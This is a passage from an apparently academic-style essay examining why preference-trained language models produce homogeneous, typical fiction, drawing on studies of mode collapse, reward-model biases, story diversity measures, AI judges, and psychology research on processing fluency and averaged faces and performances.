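Xiao and colleagues found another cause of sameness, which would remain even if the reward model reproduced people's preferences perfectly. They call it preference collapse, because minority preferences have almost no effect on the trained model's output. When $\beta$ is 1, the optimal odds of the trained model writing one response rather than another are the odds that people prefer it multiplied by the odds that the base model writes it. Suppose 60 percent of annotators prefer a sad ending to a happy one, but the base model writes the happy ending nine times as often. The trained model's odds in favour of the happy ending are then $9 \times 40/60 = 6$, so it writes that ending 86 percent of the time, although only 40 percent of annotators prefer it.

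The base model's odds are often far more lopsided than nine to one. Small differences in probability multiply with each token, so two answers to the same prompt can easily differ by a factor of thousands, especially if one is longer. When Xiao and colleagues drew pairs of answers from two small models, each model usually assigned nearly all of a pair's combined probability to one answer, while the reward model's preferences were much more even.

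A weak penalty causes the opposite problem, since it lets small differences in reward strongly affect which answer the model gives. If 51 percent of annotators prefer one of two answers and the base model finds both equally likely, the trained model gives the preferred answer 60 percent of the time at a $\beta$ of 0.1 and 98 percent of the time at 0.01. GX-Chen and colleagues therefore argue that a collapsed model is the optimum of the usual objective, and that a better training algorithm would only bring the model closer to it.

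Neither mechanism explains why a model should become more typical than its base model when answers are equally good. Without a taste for the typical, the optimum leaves the odds between such answers unchanged. But training may not follow a straight path to that optimum. Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, study training that simply maximises the average reward. The model learns from answers that it produces itself, so it gets more practice with an answer that it already gives often. They show that the odds between two answers $i$ and $j$ change over time as

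$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\frac{q_i}{q_j} = q_i a_i - q_j a_j$$

where $a_i$ is the amount by which answer $i$ beats the model's current average reward. Two equally good answers have the same $a$, so while both are above average the more probable one pulls ahead.

In a variant of the coffee example, the third joke is bad and earns a reward of 0, while the other two are equally good and earn 1. The model again starts with probabilities of 50, 30 and 20 percent. By the time the bad joke has fallen to 2 percent, the equation puts the first joke at about 73 percent and the second at 25. If the two good jokes had kept their original ratio, they would be at 61 and 37 percent. The shift towards the first joke slows as the bad joke disappears, because the reward for a good joke is then barely above the average. Sinha and colleagues call collapse inevitable, which is true of their idealised equation in the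 long run, but a real training run may stop well before that.

This kind of narrowing also occurs when human taste plays no part in the reward. d'Aliberti, Abdulhai and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR*, built a set of problems that each have several correct solutions, such as colouring the points of a graph so that no two connected points share a colour. A program checked each answer and gave every correct one the same reward. After training, the small open model Qwen2.5-3B produced a narrower range of correct solutions in 14 of 15 comparisons. In the most extreme case, the number of Python problems, out of 128, that it solved in more than one way fell from 73 to 22.

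Current commercial models also give little variety in their solutions to these problems. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol answered 128 graph problems eight times each and was right every time, but the eight answers to a problem contained only 1.16 different colourings on average. We can't tell which stage of its training caused this. d'Aliberti and colleagues also found that different models settle on different solutions, so two models together cover more of them than one. This fits a process that amplifies whichever solution happens to gain an early lead in each model better than it fits a taste shared by all annotators. When the researchers stored one example of each correct solution and made the model practise them all equally, both accuracy and variety improved, so greater accuracy did not require less variety.

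Disagreement among annotators can also favour a safe middle. Skobelev and colleagues cite earlier work showing that a reward model trained on people with different criteria in effect ranks outputs by Borda count, in which a candidate earns a point for every rival that a voter ranks below it. Suppose two equal groups judge four openings for a story. One group ranks them lyrical, plain, dull, comic, and the other ranks them comic, plain, dull, lyrical. If each group counts as one voter, the lyrical and comic openings get three points each, the dull one gets two, and the plain one wins with four. The plain opening wins even though it is nobody's favourite and nobody likes typical text as such.

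### Exaggerated features and flattery

All of this assumes the reward model has learned people's preferences correctly. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, tested five features that reward models might overvalue: length, list formatting, jargon, vagueness and flattery of the user. They had GPT-4o rewrite answers so that the two versions in a pair differed mainly in one feature. For each feature, three people and four reward models judged each of 100 pairs. On average, the presence of a feature had a correlation of +0.36 with the reward models' choices and −0.12 with people's, so the reward models favoured features that people slightly disliked.

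The training data offers a partial explanation. In a sample of 2,500 comparisons, when only one of the two answers had list formatting, annotators chose it 65.5 percent of the time. When only one had jargon, they chose it 54.4 percent of the time. Reward models seem to have exaggerated these modest preferences. For jargon and vagueness, their choices differed from the majority human choice on more than half of the test pairs. Adding training examples that marked these features as faults reduced the disagreement across all five features from 39.4 to 32.5 percent, so better data can correct some of the exaggeration.

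This complicates the argument about readers, because a developer who optimises for approval may get text that the reward model rates more highly than people do. The features also do not all make text more typical. A vague sentence fits almost anywhere and is probably easy to predict, but jargon consists of rare words.

Flattery and typicality are easy to confuse, because critics blame both on training for approval. Flattery depends on what the user has said, while typicality depends on what other people have written, so a model can praise the user's opinion in bizarre language or contradict it in stock phrases. In the experiment by Bharadwaj and colleagues, reward models chose the flattering version about as often as people did, though not always on the same pairs, and AI judges chose it far more often. Flattery may explain why people enjoy talking to a chatbot, but it cannot explain why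 a passage of fiction wins a blind test, because the readers have given the model no opinions to agree with.

### Preferred but not typical

The theory is less able to explain why assistants often use words that people seldom use. *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models* (Juzek and Ward, 2025) compares how a small Llama base model and its post-trained version continued 9,853 medical abstracts. The base model used the word "nuanced" 0.6 times per million words, and the post-trained model used it 51.4 times. The post-trained model used 814 words significantly more often than the base model did, and 813 of these were also more frequent in its text than in the human-written abstracts.

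Juzek and Ward then imitated the collection of preference data. They made 30 pairs of model-written abstracts on the same content, with many of these words in one version and few in the other. They recruited participants mainly in African countries, because technology companies often hire annotators in the Global South. After they excluded careless participants, the version with more of these words won 52.4 percent of the remaining 4,039 choices. No single reader would notice such a weak preference, but training can amplify it. If the reward model learned it exactly, training would, by the formula above, multiply the odds of the favoured version by 2.6 at a $\beta$ of 0.1 and by about 120 at 0.02.

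Here annotators pushed the model away from typical human writing. If they had preferred text to which the base model assigns high probability, they would have penalised "nuanced", so they must have liked something else about these versions, perhaps that they sounded learned. The second premise therefore needs a qualification. Training for approval makes a model's answers more alike, but the pattern they share may be rare in human writing.

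Stories show the same thing on a larger scale. In *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, Hamilton and Mimno (2026) collected 20,000 stories by giving four models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and the Allen Institute for AI five short prompts, such as "Tell me a story". Of these stories, 88.3 percent contained at least one of just 11 words, among them "Elias", "Mara", "keeper" and "clockmaker", and 51.2 percent contained a lighthouse. "Elias" was about 900 times as frequent as in a collection of 2,700 contemporary novels, and amateur stories on Reddit were no more like the models' stories than the novels were.

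The researchers searched Olmo 3's public training data for the source. Of the stories used for supervised fine-tuning, 3.0 percent contained one of the 11 words. The share was 8.0 percent among the preferred stories in the preference data and 10.9 percent in the data for the final stage of reinforcement learning, in which the model learns from rewards for its own answers. Stories containing these words are more common in the later stages, but they are still a small minority.

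A small minority could be enough in principle. If a model gave lighthouse stories a probability of 3 percent and each of 970 other settings 0.1 percent, a $\gamma$ of 3 would raise the lighthouse to about 97 percent. But sharpening of this kind preserves the order of frequency, and the order in the data is wrong. The table gives the frequency of some of the words per million:

| Word | Contemporary novels | Stories in Olmo 3's post-training data | Stories by the four models |
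|---|---|---|---|
| Mara | 3.9 | 21.7 | 5,200 |
| Elias | 2.7 | 52.7 | 2,428 |
| Elara | 0.0 | 108 | 1,221 |
| keeper | 7.2 | 10.0 | 1,495 |
| mayor | 28 | 27.4 | 198 |

The three names' frequency order in the generated stories is the reverse of their order in the post-training data. Mayors, who outnumber lighthouse keepers in both novels and training stories, are almost absent by comparison. The match is imperfect because the training stories belong to one model and the generated stories come from four. Even so, Hamilton and Mimno conclude that frequency in the training data cannot explain the pattern. They suggest, but have not tested, that training steers models away from copyrighted characters and adult content, which are common in the post-training stories, and towards the safest remaining material. Optimising for approval may therefore have made a lighthouse keeper called Elias common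 because he is inoffensive rather than because he is typical.

Preference data may not be the only reason models lose variety. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) reports that one line of models lost most of its variety in supervised fine-tuning, while a closely related line lost it in preference optimisation.

### The variety that remains

Changing the prompt recovers much of the diversity that training seems to have removed. *Verbalized Sampling* is named after a method in which the user asks for, say, five jokes about coffee with their probabilities, instead of one joke. The idea is that a request for one joke gets the most typical joke, while the most typical reply to a request for a distribution is a varied set. In tests on poems, stories and jokes, this method made the output 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse as a direct request did, and it recovered about two-thirds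 of the base model's diversity. An AI judge's score for the quality of the stories fell slightly, from 59.3 to 56.5 out of 100.

The other jokes were therefore still in the model, and training had mainly changed which one it produced first. The method's success is weaker evidence about why the model's output had narrowed. Asking for five jokes without probabilities gave a diversity score of 58.8, against 62.5 for the full method and 30.0 for a direct request. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) also found that the method did about as well as an ordinary request for a list. A list would help whether the output had narrowed because annotators like typical text, because of the base model's own probabilities, or because an early favourite pulled ahead during training.

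## How smooth and typical the outputs are when measured

The theory of preference optimisation predicts that trained models write more typical text, but not how much more typical. Researchers have measured this in stories, using three properties that people often treat as one when they call AI prose smooth or generic: predictability from word to word, even movement from sentence to sentence, and similarity among a writer's stories. Each can occur without the other two.

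### Three properties and their measures

Surprise, the average loss per token, measures the first property. "She put the kettle on the stove" and "She put the kettle on the piano" differ only in the last word, which is much more surprising in the second sentence. Many studies instead report perplexity, which is $e$ raised to the power of the surprise. A perplexity of 8 means the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among eight equally likely tokens. Both numbers depend on the scoring model, so figures from different scoring models are not directly comparable.

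To measure movement, a program turns each sentence into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for sentences with similar meanings. The distance $d_t$ between sentence $t$ and the one before it is the size of that step. Unevenness is the standard deviation of the steps divided by their average:

$$\text{unevenness} = \frac{\mathrm{sd}(d_2,\dots,d_T)}{\mathrm{mean}(d_2,\dots,d_T)}$$

Steps of 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1 give 0.1, and steps of 0.5, 1.0 and 1.5 give 0.5. The passages "She filled the kettle. She lit the stove. She made the tea" and "She filled the kettle. She lit the stove. Ten years went by" both consist of everyday phrases, but the second takes a small step and then a large one.

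The third property belongs to a collection of stories. "The mayor married a glacier" and "The dentist adopted a thunderstorm" are about equally odd as opening lines. A model that opened every story with the mayor would be very repetitive, even though each story, taken alone, would begin with a surprise. One simple measure, similar to the one that Skobelev and colleagues used for answers, is the chance that two characters picked at random from a model's stories have the same name. If name $i$ belongs to $c_i$ of the $N$ characters, this chance is

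$$\frac{\sum_i c_i(c_i-1)}{N(N-1)}$$

One measure of how much a model repeats names is the chance that two characters picked at random share one. If four of ten characters are called Elara and the other six all have different names, that chance is 12/90, or 13 percent. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde, 2026) had 20 models write stories in four languages and found an average of 7.3 percent.

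More predictable text is not always more cohesive. *LLM and Human Modes of Representation* (2026) reviews comparisons of stories that people and models told about the same sequences of film images. The models' stories were more predictable than the human stories but less cohesive.

### Predictability word by word

The cleanest comparison with human writing keeps the content fixed. *Voice Under Revision* (2026) had three models rewrite people's personal narratives and used GPT-2, an older model, to measure the perplexity of both versions. All three models made the prose more predictable, though Gemini 3.1 Pro did so only slightly. GPT-5.4 lowered average perplexity from 22.8 to 17.7, or by 22.6 percent, while Claude Sonnet lowered it by 9.4 percent and Gemini by 4.5 percent. Perplexity is the exponential of the average surprise per token, so the reductions in surprise are smaller, at roughly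 8, 3 and 1 percent.

A rewrite has to stay close to the original, so it probably understates how predictable a model is when it writes freely. Sui (2026), in *LLMs Exhibit Significantly Lower Uncertainty in Creative Writing Than Professional Writers*, gave 28 open models the beginnings of stories from The New Yorker and from a collection that writers produced in workshops. Each model wrote the next sentence, then scored its own sentence and the author's for surprise per token. The author's sentence typically scored two to four times as high. The ratio was close to 2 for every base model and higher, up to 3.9, for most post-trained models, although two model families showed no increase. Post-training changed larger models less. In the OLMo-2 family, it raised the ratio by 38 percent at 7 billion parameters and by 8 percent at 32 billion.

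This ratio combines two effects. The model's sentences may be less varied than the author's, or the model may be bad at predicting literary fiction, which makes the author's words look surprising. A model that imitated these authors perfectly would have a ratio of about 1, and even the base models are far from that. Scoring the text with a separate model mostly avoids mixing the two effects.

Nik Khah and Bahreini (2026), in *Is the Judge Its Twin?*, did so for two families of 7-billion-parameter models, OLMo-2 and Zephyr. Every checkpoint, meaning a saved copy of the model from one stage of training, wrote 20 very short stories for each of ten prompts. The base model of the other family then scored them. The table shows how much less surprising the stories were than those of the family's own base model:

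| Stage | OLMo-2 | Zephyr |
|---|---|---|
| After supervised fine-tuning | 9.2% | 24.9% |
| After preference optimisation | 7.0% | 24.0% |
| After reinforcement learning on checkable tasks | 7.7% | (no such stage) |

For Zephyr, this is a fall in perplexity from about 8.2 to 4.9. The comparison is with stories written by base models, not humans. Base models ramble, so part of the drop may come from better coherence.

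The timing of the drop is a problem for the second premise, because nearly all of it came from supervised fine-tuning, in which the models imitate chosen example answers, and none came from preference optimisation, which trains directly on people's preferences. Preference optimisation did change a second measurement, in which Nik Khah and Bahreini took each story's surprise under the family's final model and subtracted its surprise under the family's base model. For OLMo-2 the result was +0.43 per token for the base model's stories, −0.12 after supervised fine-tuning and −0.57 after preference optimisation. The last stage therefore moved the stories closer to the patterns the family acquired in post-training without making them more predictable to an outside model. Repeated stock details, such as lighthouse keepers called Elias, would have this effect.

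### Why typical text is not the most probable text

Low surprise does not always mean typical text, because the most probable text is itself unusual. In the earlier example of ten writers, each writer makes the common choice 60 percent of the time. The most probable passage of twenty choices has the common one every time, but only about one in 27,000 of their passages is like that. A typical passage has about twelve common choices and eight others. A text that always used the likeliest word would therefore look unlike anything a person would write.

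Holtzman and colleagues reported in 2019 that the most likely text from language models of the time became extremely repetitive. In *Trading Off Diversity and Quality in Natural Language Generation*, Zhang, Duckworth and colleagues (2020) asked 146 crowdworkers to rate the quality of 100 passages whose probability under the model varied widely. Average ratings rose with probability until the log probability of the whole passage reached about −58, then fell as probability increased further. For a 30-token passage, that is an average of about −1.9 per token.

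Their examples show that low surprise is a sign of typical text only down to a point. GPT-2's continuation of one prompt, with a log probability of −229, was a string of garbled names. For a news report about the Atlanta Falcons, an American football team, a continuation at −74 was reasonable sports reporting, while one at −14 repeated the opening of the prompt. Fewer than 0.5 percent of GPT-2's ordinary samples were more probable than text at the peak in ratings, so this kind of repetition is mainly a problem for programs that search for the most probable text.

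High surprise can come from a good idea or from a mistake. In *Death of the Novel(ty)* (2025), each standard deviation of extra perplexity roughly doubled the odds that annotators called an expression creative. In text by two OLMo models, however, less predictable expressions also made less sense in context, a pattern that did not appear in human text.

Nik Khah and Bahreini had the same difficulty when they tried to make Zephyr's stories less predictable without making them worse. Raising the temperature from 1.0 to 1.3 added 0.77 to the average surprise per token. They then read four pairs of stories without knowing which was which, and preferred the lower-temperature story every time. In one high-temperature story, a map shows a river that, according to the next line, has not existed for centuries. Four pairs and two readers are very little evidence, but this is the kind of fault one would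 expect from choosing words more randomly.

Larger comparisons find only a weak link between surprise and quality, and its direction varies. Sui scored the quality of passages with a model trained on experts' preferences. More surprising passages scored slightly higher, with average correlations of 0.07 for the authors' continuations and 0.11 for the models'. In about a third of the tests, scores peaked at a high but not extreme level of surprise. In *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models*, Tutone, Franceschelli and Musolesi (2026) had people blindly rate 100 stories from a Reddit writing forum and 100 by five recent models. People rated the less predictable stories slightly lower. The strongest correlation, with how effective a story seemed, was −0.23.

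The two results may differ because Sui's human texts came from skilled writers, whose unusual choices are more often good ones, or because a model that scores quality judges texts differently from human readers. Either way, a correlation of −0.23 accounts for only about 5 percent of the variation in ratings. If people like AI prose, its word-by-word predictability, at least as measured here, can be only a small part of the reason.

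### Even movement within a story

Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Narrative Flattening*, looked at how stories move. They took 3,023 stories from The New Yorker, 230 from the workshop collection that Sui also used, and 100 from StoryStar, a website where anyone can publish. They cut each story off at four points, between 40 and 90 percent of the way through, and had four checkpoints of a 32-billion-parameter Olmo model continue it. They then compared these continuations with what the author had written. A classifier, a program that assigns labels, also marked the main emotion in each sentence. The results for The New Yorker were:

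| | Authors | Base model | After supervised fine-tuning | After preference optimisation | Final model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unevenness of topic shifts | 0.105 | 0.096 | 0.089 | 0.081 | 0.081 |
| Sentences of conflict | 20% | 47% | 11% | 8% | 8% |
| Sentences of surprise or curiosity | 21% | 33% | 26% | 14% | 13% |
| Neutral sentences | 29% | 13% | 35% | 43% | 45% |

The base model's topic shifts were 8 percent less uneven than human authors', and the gap grew to 15 percent after supervised fine-tuning and 22 percent after preference optimisation. The last stage, reinforcement learning on checkable tasks, did not widen it further. Preference optimisation therefore made this model's topic shifts more even, but it did not make the 7-billion-parameter models' stories more predictable word by word.

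The trained model's steps varied less than the authors' but were slightly longer on average, at 1.17 against 1.13. Li and colleagues also shuffled the sentences of each continuation. This lowered the authors' unevenness by 0.023, to about 0.081, which matched the trained model's text before shuffling. It lowered the model's unevenness by only 0.005. Authors stay on one subject for several sentences and then jump, and most of that pattern is missing from the model's stories.

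In one example, the narrator of the human continuation floats in the sea and wishes the moment could last forever, but then a bell clangs from the boat and the swim is over. The trained model, given the same opening, wrote a single scene of steadily rising suspense about a shadow on the seabed. The unevenness was 0.42 for the human continuation and 0.11 for the model's. The model's version is more coherent from one sentence to the next, and a reader might well prefer that.

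Even the base model's 8 percent may partly reflect the set-up, because that model received only the raw text while the later checkpoints also received instructions. When Li and colleagues gave the base model instructions too, its unevenness was 0.100, against 0.101 for the human versions of the same stories. Without instructions, it also came close to the human level on the two amateur collections. Imitation alone therefore seems to reduce unevenness very little.

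The base model wrote far more conflict than the human authors did, and post-training reduced it to well below the human level. After post-training, sentences expressing fear or sadness were slightly more common than in the human text, so the output did not lose all strong emotion. The classifier identified the correct emotion group, out of four, for only about two-thirds of test sentences. Li and colleagues calculate that errors of this kind would make the difference between human and model text look smaller than it is.

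Professional fiction lost the most emotion when the model continued it. Conflict, surprise and curiosity together fell from 41 to 21 percent of sentences for The New Yorker, from 27 to 20 percent for the workshop stories and from 23 to 17 percent for StoryStar. The model's continuations ended up at nearly the same level whatever the source, so the stories that started highest fell the most. The unevenness of topic shifts, by contrast, fell about as much for StoryStar as for The New Yorker.

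Li and colleagues point out that the model's style is further from The New Yorker's stories, which are professionally edited, than from amateur fiction. This is their reply to the objection that a good editor also cuts melodrama and smooths a jerky plot. A trained model's fiction is more like amateur fiction with less variation, so its measured smoothness should not be confused with professional polish.

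Post-trained versions of three other model families, Qwen, Llama and Gemma, also had more even topic shifts and less strong emotion than their base versions on all three collections, although Gemma's change in topic shifts was sometimes tiny. The study did not test readers, so it cannot show whether people notice or mind the evenness.

### Sameness across stories

Li and colleagues also compared style across stories. For The New Yorker, the final model's style varied about half as much from story to story as the human writers' did. Part of this difference is expected, because the comparison is between one model and many writers. A fairer comparison is with the base model, an earlier version of the same model. Across five continuations of the same opening, the final model's style varied 0.43 times as much as the base model's. The size of the reduction in variation also depends on the measure.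 For simple features such as comma frequency, the final model had 0.73 times the human variation.

*Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* follows such losses through three lines of 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 models that start from the same base model. Each model gave 16 answers to every prompt in 15 tasks, and the researchers measured how far apart the answers' meanings were. The table shows how much of the base model's variety was left:

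| Training line | After supervised fine-tuning | After preference optimisation | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Think | 38% | 34% | 38% |
| Instruct | 62% | 39% | 34% |
| RL-Zero | (skipped) | (skipped) | 93% |

The Think and Instruct lines went through the same three kinds of training but learned from different data. The Think line lost most of its variety by imitating example answers from only two other AI models. The Instruct line started from that narrowed model and trained on answers from a wider range of sources, which restored about 40 percent of the lost variety. Preference optimisation then removed much of the variety the Instruct line had regained, but it removed little from the Think line because little was left.

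The data affected when the variety disappeared, but both lines ended up with nearly the same amount. The two lines differ in more than the breadth of their data, so the result does not isolate a cause. But it weakens any explanation based only on annotators' taste for typical text, because a model can lose most of its variety before it is trained on anyone's preferences. The RL-Zero models, which learned from rewards alone, without example answers or preference data, kept nearly all of their variety.

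A model's outputs can become less varied without becoming worse. On one programming test, more than 90 percent of the drop in variety came from the disappearance of wrong answers, but on a test of following instructions, most of it came from less variety among correct answers. The drop can't be divided this way for stories, which have no correct answers. For story prompts, the base model's 16 answers were about as varied as 6.9 completely different ones, and those of the final Think and Instruct models were about as varied as 2.6.

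Vocabulary showed the opposite trend. On story prompts, a measure of varied wording rose from 0.23 to 0.80 in the Think line, while the variety of meaning fell from 0.54 to 0.20. The trained model told much the same story in many different words. A reader who sees only one story would not notice this, so a test that shows each person one passage cannot detect it.

Character names show how hard this sameness is to remove. Mozo Quesada and colleagues found that banning a list of names just made other names common. They got much better results when the model wrote each story with blanks for the names and proposed several sets of names, and a program chose a set that earlier stories had rarely used. The chance that two characters shared a name then fell from 7.3 to 0.4 percent.

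### What AI judges prefer

Developers and researchers often use AI models to judge stories because human readers are slow and expensive. If these models give higher scores to predictable text, they could reward the patterns that training produces and rate a model's stories higher than people would.

Tutone and colleagues had a large open model rate the same 200 stories as their human participants. On a scale from 1 to 5, it gave the AI stories higher average scores than the human stories on all 11 qualities, and it gave every AI story a 5 for creativity. People rated the two groups nearly equally, with clear differences only in authenticity and elaboration, where the AI stories scored higher. The AI judge even rated the AI stories as more surprising, which people did not. Its scores for all 11 qualities tended to fall as a story's perplexity rose. Nik Khah and Bahreini cite an earlier study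 by Wataoka and colleagues with a similar result, in which AI judges gave easily predicted text higher scores than human raters did.

Nik Khah and Bahreini used their checkpoints as judges to test whether post-training gives a model this taste along with its style. Each judge compared 200 pairs of stories by the other model family, in both orders, and the researchers recorded the probability it gave to each answer. When the judges were asked which story was better, training increased each judge's preference for the more predictable story by less than one percentage point, if at all. The estimate is imprecise because the study used only ten prompts, and an increase of about five points remains possible for the pairs that differed most in predictability.

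These findings are compatible. Tutone and colleagues compared human stories with AI stories, which differ in many ways besides predictability, so their judge may have responded to some other feature of AI prose. Nik Khah and Bahreini used only model-written stories and much smaller judges, and they measured only what training added. The OLMo-2 base model slightly favored predictable stories before any post-training, so some of the preference may come from learning to predict text.

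Post-training did damage the small judges in another way. Nik Khah and Bahreini checked whether each judge could tell a story from the same words in random order. Every judge passed when asked which was better, but only the two base models passed when asked which was more creative. All five post-trained models failed that question, and one chose the scrambled version 87 percent of the time. It may have treated "creative" as "unusual".

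Results that depend on AI judges therefore need some caution. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, GPT-4.1 mini judged the final Think and Instruct models' stories better than the base model's in more than 97 percent of comparisons. Human readers would probably also prefer a finished story to a base model's rambling, though perhaps by a smaller margin.

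## Why people like what is easy to process and typical

Psychologists have mainly used pictures, faces and music, and much less often prose, to test whether people like things that are typical and easy to process. One influential explanation is processing fluency, or how easily a person perceives and understands something. In *Processing Fluency and Aesthetic Pleasure*, Reber, Schwarz and Winkielman (2004) propose that features such as symmetry or a sharp outline make a thing easier to process, and that this ease feels mildly good. People then take the good feeling for a response to the thing itself, so they like it more.

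Reber and colleagues' theory is about beauty, which they define as the pleasure an object gives immediately, without any reasoning. Most of the experiments they review concern mild pleasures, such as that of looking at a vase. They treat aesthetic value, which critics argue about, as separate because a work can have it without giving pleasure.

### Testing the chain

To rule out reasons other than ease that people might like a sharp picture, Reber and colleagues made pictures easier to recognise without changing them. They showed people slightly degraded images of everyday objects, each preceded by an outline flashed too briefly to notice. When the outline matched the object, people recognised the object faster and liked the picture more. In another experiment, people who saw circles briefly preferred those with high contrast against their background. When the circles stayed on the screen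 for ten seconds, long enough to make any circle easy to see, contrast no longer affected the ratings. If people liked contrast for its own sake, it should have affected these ratings too.

Sensors on the face provide evidence that easy processing feels good. Within three seconds of seeing an easy picture, and before rating it, people showed slightly more activity in the cheek muscle used for smiling, while the muscle used for frowning did not respond.

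People seem to judge things by the pleasant feeling that easy processing produces, and to ignore that feeling once they have another explanation for it. Winkielman and Fazendeiro showed people pictures after related or unrelated words, for instance a lock after "key" or a desk after "snow". People liked the pictures more after related words. The researchers then repeated the experiment with background music. Participants who were told that the music might affect how easily things came to mind still preferred the pictures that followed related words, but the preference disappeared among those told that it might affect their feelings.

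The theory only partly supports Read's suspicion that readers will turn against smooth prose when they learn to associate it with machines. Reber and colleagues expect people to discount ease of processing that comes from something irrelevant, such as music in the room, but to keep trusting ease that comes from the thing's own features, such as symmetry. They call this an untested conjecture. Smoothness is a feature of the text whoever wrote it, so readers who follow this rule would keep liking it.

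### Repetition and better understanding

People also come to like things by encountering them repeatedly, which psychologists call the mere-exposure effect. Repetition makes a thing easier to process, so Reber and colleagues treat the effect as a case of fluency. But ease of processing can raise liking at first sight, as it did with the flashed outlines, and repetition can lower liking. In one experiment Reber and colleagues review, liking rose over the first nine exposures. By 27 exposures, it had risen further if the repetition was hard to notice and fallen if it was obvious. De Vries, Holland and colleagues (2010) also question the common assumption that familiar things always feel pleasant.

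Ease of processing can also change what a person takes in from a picture or text. Reber and colleagues give the example of a blurred picture of a rotting carcass. Each further look makes the picture easier to see, which is pleasant in itself, but also makes the carcass more vivid. Similarly, readers may like a clearly written story because they can follow its good plot, not because they enjoy the ease of reading. These two effects are hard to separate in experiments on prose, since nearly any change that makes a passage easier to read also makes it easier to understand.

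### Dots, squares and diamonds

Patterns of dots avoid this difficulty because they have no content. *Prototypes Are Attractive Because They Are Easy on the Mind* (Winkielman, Halberstadt and colleagues, 2006) used them to test whether ease of processing explains why people like prototypes, the most typical members of a category. The researchers made each prototype by placing eight dots at random on a grid, then moved the dots to create four levels of distortion. After looking at 80 distorted versions of two prototypes, 68 students rated the attractiveness of 120 new patterns, then sorted them into the two categories as fast as they could. A second experiment, with 66 students, used distorted versions of a square and a diamond.

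Students found the less distorted patterns more attractive and sorted them faster. The table gives the correlations:

| | Random dots | Square and diamond |
|---|---|---|
| Distortion and sorting time | 0.45 | 0.66 |
| Sorting time and attractiveness | −0.48 | −0.78 |
| Distortion and attractiveness | −0.37 | −0.80 |
| Distortion and attractiveness, with sorting time held constant | −0.20 | −0.62 |

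The last row estimates how strongly distortion would predict attractiveness among patterns that took equally long to sort. With $D$ for distortion, $T$ for sorting time and $A$ for attractiveness, the formula is

$$r_{DA\cdot T} = \frac{r_{DA} - r_{DT}\,r_{TA}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{DT}^2)(1-r_{TA}^2)}}$$

If ease were the whole explanation, these figures would be close to zero. In a standard regression calculation from the same correlations, ease accounts for about half of the effect of distortion for the random dots, and a little over a third for the square and diamond. Winkielman and colleagues suggest that some of the rest comes from symmetry, or from a judgement that a distorted square is a poor square. They measured sorting speed but didn't manipulate it, so some other property could have made a pattern both quick to sort and attractive. Because they averaged each pattern's ratings over all the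 students, the correlations overstate how well distortion predicts one person's taste.

In a third experiment, 21 students looked at 15 distortions of a prototype, then saw the prototype for the first time. They liked it more than the prototype of an unfamiliar category, and their smiling muscles responded within a second. They did not reliably prefer a distorted pattern they had already seen once to a new one. The students therefore liked a pattern that was new to them but typical of what they had just been looking at. In this experiment, typicality depended on what one person had recently seen, whereas the typicality of a model's text depends on its training data.

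Vogel et al. (2020) suggest a rival explanation of these results. People can identify a prototype with more certainty than any other member of its category, so they may prefer it simply because they dislike uncertainty.

### Average faces and better ones

Francis Galton noticed in the nineteenth century that typical faces are attractive. As FaceLab's *The ‘Averageness Hypothesis’ of attractiveness* recounts, he projected photographs of many people onto one piece of film, and his colleagues agreed that the blends looked better than the people in them. In *Attractive Faces Are Only Average*, Langlois and Roggman (1990) blended three sets of male faces and three sets of female faces by computer. Adults judged the composites more attractive than almost all of the individual faces, and the more faces a composite contained, the more attractive they found it.

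People tend to find average faces attractive, and Winkielman and colleagues cite studies in which people also preferred typical dogs, fish, cars and watches. This suggests a more general cause than the obvious biological one, that an average face indicates a healthy mate. Symmetry does not fully explain the appeal of average faces either. Rhodes, Sumich and Byatt (1999), in *Are Average Facial Configurations Attractive Only Because of Their Symmetry?*, found that averageness and symmetry contributed independently to attractiveness.

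The title of Langlois and Roggman's paper goes too far, however. Perrett, May and Yoshikawa (1994), in *Facial shape and judgements of female attractiveness*, compared the average shape of a whole set of faces with the average of its most attractive members. According to FaceLab, the set had 60 women and the attractive group had 15. The researchers then exaggerated the difference between the two averages:

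$$\text{exaggerated face} = m_{15} + k\,(m_{15} - m_{60}), \qquad k > 0$$

Here $m_{60}$ and $m_{15}$ are the average shapes of the two groups, and $k$ sets the amount of exaggeration. People preferred the average of the 15 to the average of the 60, and the exaggerated face to both, although it was the least average of the three. Japanese and Caucasian observers had the same preferences. Debruine, Jones and colleagues (2007) ran five further experiments in *Dissociating averageness and attractiveness* and also concluded that some non-average features are particularly attractive.

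The fluency account could still explain the appeal of exaggerated faces if exaggeration makes a face easier to process, and people do sometimes recognise a caricature faster than an accurate picture. But Rhodes and Tremewan (1996), in *Averageness, Exaggeration, and Facial Attractiveness*, found that caricatures were not attractive. An ordinary caricature exaggerates whatever is odd about one person, whereas Perrett and colleagues exaggerated what attractive faces have in common. Attractiveness evidently depends on the direction in which a face differs from the average, as well as on how much it differs.

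Preference optimisation is closer to the procedure of Perrett and colleagues than to plain averaging, because it strengthens whatever distinguishes the answers people chose from those they rejected. This may be why a trained model can overuse "nuanced", a word rare in human writing, and still please its annotators. If so, some of the appeal of a model's prose comes from atypical features, which the third premise does not cover.

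### An averaged pianist

Musical performances are closer to writing than faces are, because a performer makes deliberate choices that averaging removes. Bruno Repp tested the effect of averaging on piano performances in 1997. *How to quantify individuality in music performance?* (Wöllner, 2013) reports that Repp averaged only the timing and kept the tone, loudness and pitches the same in every version. Experienced listeners ranked the averaged performances above the real ones for quality, whether the pianists were students or professionals, but lower for individuality.

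Together, the two rankings suggest that listeners can prefer the average and still find it dull. *Analysis of piano performance* (1999) similarly describes an average of 22 recordings as accurate and musically acceptable but lacking individuality and a bit monotonous. Readers in a blind test who are asked only which of two passages is better written may therefore choose the one they would also call less individual.

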